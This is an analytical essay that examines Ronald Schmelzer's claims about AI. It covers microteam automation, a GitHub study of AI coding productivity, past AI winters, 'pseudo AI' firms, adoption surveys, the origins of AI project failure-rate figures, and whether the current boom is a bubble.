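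Few small shops will want to run their own language model. A cheaper way to reduce their dependence on a supplier is to keep their documents, prompts and test messages outside its product. If the price doubles, the shop can run the same tests on a competitor's model to see whether it is good enough.

### Growing without hiring

Since leaving PMI, Schmelzer has addressed business owners more than employees. His Scalebrate podcast, *Exponential Scale*, is meant to help small teams, which he calls microteams, "scale without scaling headcount". The first principle in its *Tiny Teams, Massive Impact* is to automate before hiring.

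This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that AI is there to help staff, except when a person works alone. Someone in that position who saves two hours a day keeps those hours, because the worker and the employer are the same person. No existing job is lost, although someone else may not be hired as a result.

His main argument, in Exponential Scale's *Hiring Without Hiring*, is that most founders lack coordination more than they lack talent, and that they can recover 10 to 20 hours a week by eliminating, automating and systemising work. The worry about coordination is sound, because doubling a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who may need to keep each other informed from 10 to 45. A good manager, though, will make sure that most of those pairs rarely have to talk.

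The examples in Schmelzer's *What Can You Learn from 22 Microteam Success Stories?* are weaker. They include OnlyFans, with 42 employees and $37.6 million in revenue per employee, along with Craigslist, Doom and Minecraft. The last three succeeded long before ChatGPT, so they show that small teams could grow without generative AI. OnlyFans depends on a huge number of creators who are not on its payroll. The list also contains only one failure, which makes it useless for estimating how often small teams succeed.

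More recent guests raise similar problems. Ben Broca runs Polsia, which uses AI agents to operate other people's businesses. The podcast's notes credit it with over $6 million in annual recurring revenue, about 5,000 customers and no staff besides Broca. This is remarkable evidence that people will pay for Polsia, but it doesn't show that the businesses it runs make money. Cupkin, a maker of children's sticker books, keeps its team small partly by using outside agencies, whose staff do some of its work. Proposify went from 110 people to about 55 because it was nine months from running out of cash.

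Better evidence comes from software, where small teams perhaps have the most to gain. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

Developers who used the full range of AI tools made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. The gap was wider with tools that write code alongside the developer, where lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%.

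Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, take a single stage of production in which code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) count equally. The equal weights are invented, but the standard formula for output (*Y*) is then:

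*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21. Unlimited code would raise it only to about 1.26. Software passes through several stages like this, and some of the gain disappears at each.

New apps increased in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use and could not measure releases by agents that work alone, so it can't show what a company like Polsia might achieve. Its estimates for one coding tool also rose sharply after a stronger model came out, which suggests that later tools may do better.

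The result gives Schmelzer's claims mixed support. A developer who releases 30% more without a new colleague has gained something valuable, and in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article on the study, Eastwood calls smaller teams "an obvious first step". But 30% is far less than the tenfold growth in output that Schmelzer's podcast advertised in *Interview with Wade Foster, CEO of Zapier*. Eastwood also describes moving resources, possibly including new hires, to the later stages where work piles up. A founder who already has more code than anyone can review may need to hire a reviewer before automating anything else.

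## Whether the generative AI boom repeats earlier AI hype

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI collapse after developers fail to deliver what they promised. One began in the mid-1970s and another in the late 1980s. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, Schmelzer and Walch devoted an episode to whether a third was approaching.

### How the two AI winters began

The first AI winter followed years of heavy spending, much of it by the US military. Projects ranged from robots to the machine translation of Russian documents, and according to ICAEW's *The history of AI winters*, none came close to working in the real world as proposed. Governments and funding agencies commissioned reports that turned out gloomy, and funders cut research budgets around the world.

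Many early programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, which works only for small problems. With ten options at each step, a three-step plan has 1,000 possible sequences and a ten-step plan has ten billion. A program that solved a toy puzzle for its funders could therefore be useless on a real problem. In a Forbes article summarised in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Winter Coming?*, Walch blamed limited computing power. That was part of the problem, but a computer 1,000 times faster could have searched plans only three steps longer in the same time.

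Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. A bank might write a rule against lending to anyone who had just changed jobs, then need exceptions for people who had been promoted or whose employer had merged. The rules became expensive to maintain. By the middle of the decade, companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI. In 1984 the researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned a conference that the enthusiasm was excessive and disappointment would follow, and the collapse began three years later.

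In AI Today's *Is the next AI Winter approaching?* (2022), Schmelzer and Walch discussed declines in investment, interest and research as the three main reasons for a winter, though these are more like symptoms than causes. Nine days after ChatGPT came out, in AI Today's *AI Glossary Series* (2022), the hosts still presented AI as subject to the same waves of hype and decline as any other technology.

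Two years later, in *Why Most AI Projects Fail*, Schmelzer and Walch (2024) wrote that overpromising and underdelivering was the primary problem behind the earlier winters. This fits both winters but can't be the whole explanation, because developers often overpromise without causing one. In their review of 2023 on AI Today, they said self-driving cars had fallen short of their hype, in a year when OpenAI, Anthropic and others raised billion-dollar rounds. Investors disappointed with cars could put their money into language models instead.

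### What Schmelzer expected before ChatGPT

Schmelzer set out his view of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in February 2021, in TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence examples remain out of reach*. He defined AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, able to adapt to new domains even where information is sparse. Narrow AI can do only the tasks its developers trained it for. He thought researchers were at least a breakthrough or two away from AGI. He listed basic common sense and having a normal conversation among the simple tasks still out of reach.

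ChatGPT was holding fairly normal conversations 22 months later. Schmelzer knew about the technology, since the article mentions that GPT-3 was getting a lot of attention. He missed how much developers could improve the same kind of model by enlarging it and training it on human feedback.

The article was less certain about the future than its title suggests. Schmelzer wrote that many decades of research undoubtedly lay ahead, but ended by saying "we just don't know" and that AGI might be close or might stay out of reach forever. His uncertainty has held up much better than his forecast of many decades.

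By late 2024, Schmelzer had moved the limit he saw for AI from conversation to reasoning, and the physics results of 2026 have since passed that limit too. Both times, he expected a weakness of the current models to last. Anyone who predicts an AI winter because today's models can't do a particular task is making the same assumption, which has been unreliable lately.

### Pseudo AI and the Red Queen

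Schmelzer still had reasons to distrust the industry. In AI Today's *Pseudo AI*, from February 2024, he and Walch discussed companies that claim to use AI for work that people are doing. Bloomberg reported in 2016 on people who spent 12 hours a day pretending to be chatbots for scheduling services such as X.ai and Clara. Expensify admitted in 2017 that people had transcribed at least some of the receipts it claimed to process with its scanning software. More recently, a person just beside a Tesla robot seemed to be controlling its movements, and Cruise's robotaxis needed human assistance every four to five miles.

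A Cruise car that calls for help every few miles still does most of the driving, whereas a typist who reads a receipt for Expensify has done the whole job. Both kinds of human help matter to investors because software is valuable largely for how little each extra customer costs to serve. If a person has to help with every receipt, the wage bill grows with the business. None of these examples involves a language model, and they are too few to show how common the practice was. They are still good evidence that a polished demonstration proves little, which funders in the 1970s had also learned.

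Later that year, on *Pondering AI*, Schmelzer urged people to hurry. He compared life with AI to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where people have to run as fast as they can to stay in the same place. He said that when project managers asked how AI would affect them in the next 5 to 10 years, he told them they would be lucky to have 5 to 10 months. The warning was also a sales pitch, since he then offered PMI's help in keeping up.

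The comparison is an odd one for someone promoting AI. Suppose two estate agents both start using AI to write their listings in half the time. Neither sells more houses, and both now pay for a subscription. An agent who refused to use it might do even worse, but in such a boom everyone would use AI and few would make money from it. Schmelzer also said that a new model might do something completely amazing six months later. That is a reason to keep following the technology, but it weakens the case for rushing to adopt it, since the next model may make techniques learned this year unnecessary.

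### Whether generative AI has crossed the chasm

Geoffrey Moore's book *Crossing the Chasm* describes a gap between the enthusiasts who buy a new technology early and the pragmatic buyers who make up most of the market. Enthusiasts will put up with a product that half works, but pragmatists want to hear from a similar business that it works, and a new product may not have any such customers yet. In AI Today's *Has AI Crossed the Chasm?*, released two days after the episode on pseudo AI, Schmelzer and Walch concluded that generative AI appeared to have crossed the chasm. They thought autonomous vehicles and robots were not yet near it.

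Moore's chasm comes after the innovators and early adopters, who conventionally make up the first 16% of everyone who will eventually adopt. These groups come from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who classified people by how early they adopted something relative to the average date. If adoption dates follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of adopters are more than two standard deviations early (innovators), and another 13.5% are between one and two standard deviations early (early adopters).

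Three surveys from 2026 allow a rough test. Fortune reported the US Census Bureau's figures on businesses in December. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports employees' answers about the third quarter, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports companies' answers about profit.

| Measure | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
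| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US businesses that use AI | 25% | Census Bureau |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey |

AI is well past the 16% mark if any use counts, but exactly on it if only daily use does. McKinsey's figure is also above 16%, but it had not risen since the previous survey, and "any effect" could be a very small one. The rows can't come from comparable groups of companies, because 37% of companies can't profit from something that only 25% use.

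AI use also varies widely between industries, which an average does not show. According to the Census Bureau, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, so a seller of software tools may have crossed the chasm long before a seller to builders does. Rogers's percentages are shares of eventual adopters, whose number nobody knows yet. If only half of US businesses ever use AI, the present 25% is already half of the eventual adopters.

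Schmelzer and Walch were therefore probably right about occasional use, at least by 2026, though these surveys can't show that they were right in February 2024. The surveys also cover older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection. Because a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, people can use one without making the decision that Moore's pragmatist has to make. A better test would be how many businesses renew a paid contract after the first year. Schmelzer's 5 to 10 months seems to have been too short for much of the workforce, since 47% of employees use AI less than a few times a year or never.

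### Where the 80% and 95% failure figures come from

Widespread use would mean less if almost every AI project failed. Schmelzer cited no source for his 80% failure rate, and he and Walch cited none for the 70–80% they gave in writing three weeks later.

Bojinov (2023) had already written in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, published in Harvard Business Review, that "some estimates" put the failure rate of AI projects as high as 80%, almost double that of corporate IT projects a decade earlier. People often credit the figure to the research institute RAND, but ITPro attributes it to other research that RAND cited. RAND's own researchers interviewed 65 experts about why projects fail. Those interviews can identify causes but not a failure rate, because nobody counted how many projects in a sample succeeded.

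Schmelzer may also have had pilot projects in mind. In *How to Get Your Machine Learning Project Past the Pilot Stage*, Walch and Schmelzer said that by most estimates fewer than 20% of machine learning projects get past the pilot. But stopping a pilot is not always a failure, since a company may try five ideas cheaply, intending to keep only one.

A similar figure, 85%, shows how loosely people treat these numbers. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that it began as a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Articles then reported this forecast as a finding that 85% of projects fail to deliver.

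Schmelzer's account of the causes has better support than his number. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* found that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning data. It recommends focusing on the problem instead of the technology and committing each team to one problem for at least a year. This is close to what CPMAI teaches.

The 95% figure dates from August 2025 and comes from NANDA, an MIT project that designs ways for AI agents to work together online. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 AI projects. They reported that 95% of pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Walch repeated the figure that November in her own Fortune article (2025). NANDA might gain if companies decided that current methods don't work and tried its agents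 instead, though Fortune's reporter found no sign that it had skewed the results.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin found a more serious problem in the report itself. Its famous 5% success rate includes the 80% of surveyed companies that had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of every 100 companies, 20 ran a pilot and five of those reported success within six months, so the failure rate among companies that tried was 75%. That is still high, but the report also set a very demanding standard for success. The 5% figure does not count the regular use of tools like ChatGPT by over 90% of staff at the companies surveyed.

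Gartner (2026) offers a more useful breakdown, from a survey of 782 managers of IT infrastructure in late 2025. They reported that 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% fell in between. The failure rate is 72%, within Schmelzer's range, if anything short of full success counts as failure, and 20% if only outright failures count. The managers were judging their own projects in one field, so neither rate applies to AI in general. But a manager who hears that 80% of AI projects fail needs to know how the speaker defines failure before using that figure to decide whether to cancel a project.

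### Whether the boom is a bubble

People who call the boom a bubble may mean that AI companies are overvalued, that AI projects disappoint the businesses paying for them, or that the technology has stopped improving. Any of these could be true without the others.

The best argument that the AI boom is a bubble links disappointing projects to overvalued companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) notes that the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, rose 16-fold in the three years to October 2025. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first public company worth $4 trillion. That valuation makes sense only if chip sales stay very high for years. The data-centre owners that buy the chips must recover the cost from their customers. If too many of those customers see no profit from AI, they will spend less, the data-centre owners will order fewer chips, and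 share prices will fall along the whole supply chain.

This could happen even if AI works well. Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion, which is 20 times the $5 billion a year they expect it to earn. If it earns $2 billion and they still value it at 20 times profit, it is worth $40 billion. Shareholders have lost 60% of their money, even though the company is profitable and its customers may be very happy with it.

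A crash in share prices is not the same as an AI winter. Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, accepted that a crash could come but argued that today's models would remain useful afterwards, which he saw as the difference from past winters. A firm that saves an hour a day by using AI for meeting notes would have no reason to stop because Nvidia's shares had fallen. Fortune (2025) wrote in October that past winters usually followed research that exposed a technique's limits, failed real-world adoption, or most often both. Adoption in 2026 is disappointing in places, mainly on profit, but research such as the physics results has shown new capabilities.

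That strongly counters the claim that the technology has stalled, but a crash could still hurt research. Universities and armies paid for much of the early work on AI, but private investors now pay for much of the most expensive training. If those investors lost enough money, companies could cut back on new models while hundreds of millions of people kept using the old ones. Investment and research would then decline but interest would not, so only two of the three declines Schmelzer and Walch listed in 2022 would occur. The two earlier AI winters were different because AI had few ordinary users in the 1970s and 1980s to sustain interest.
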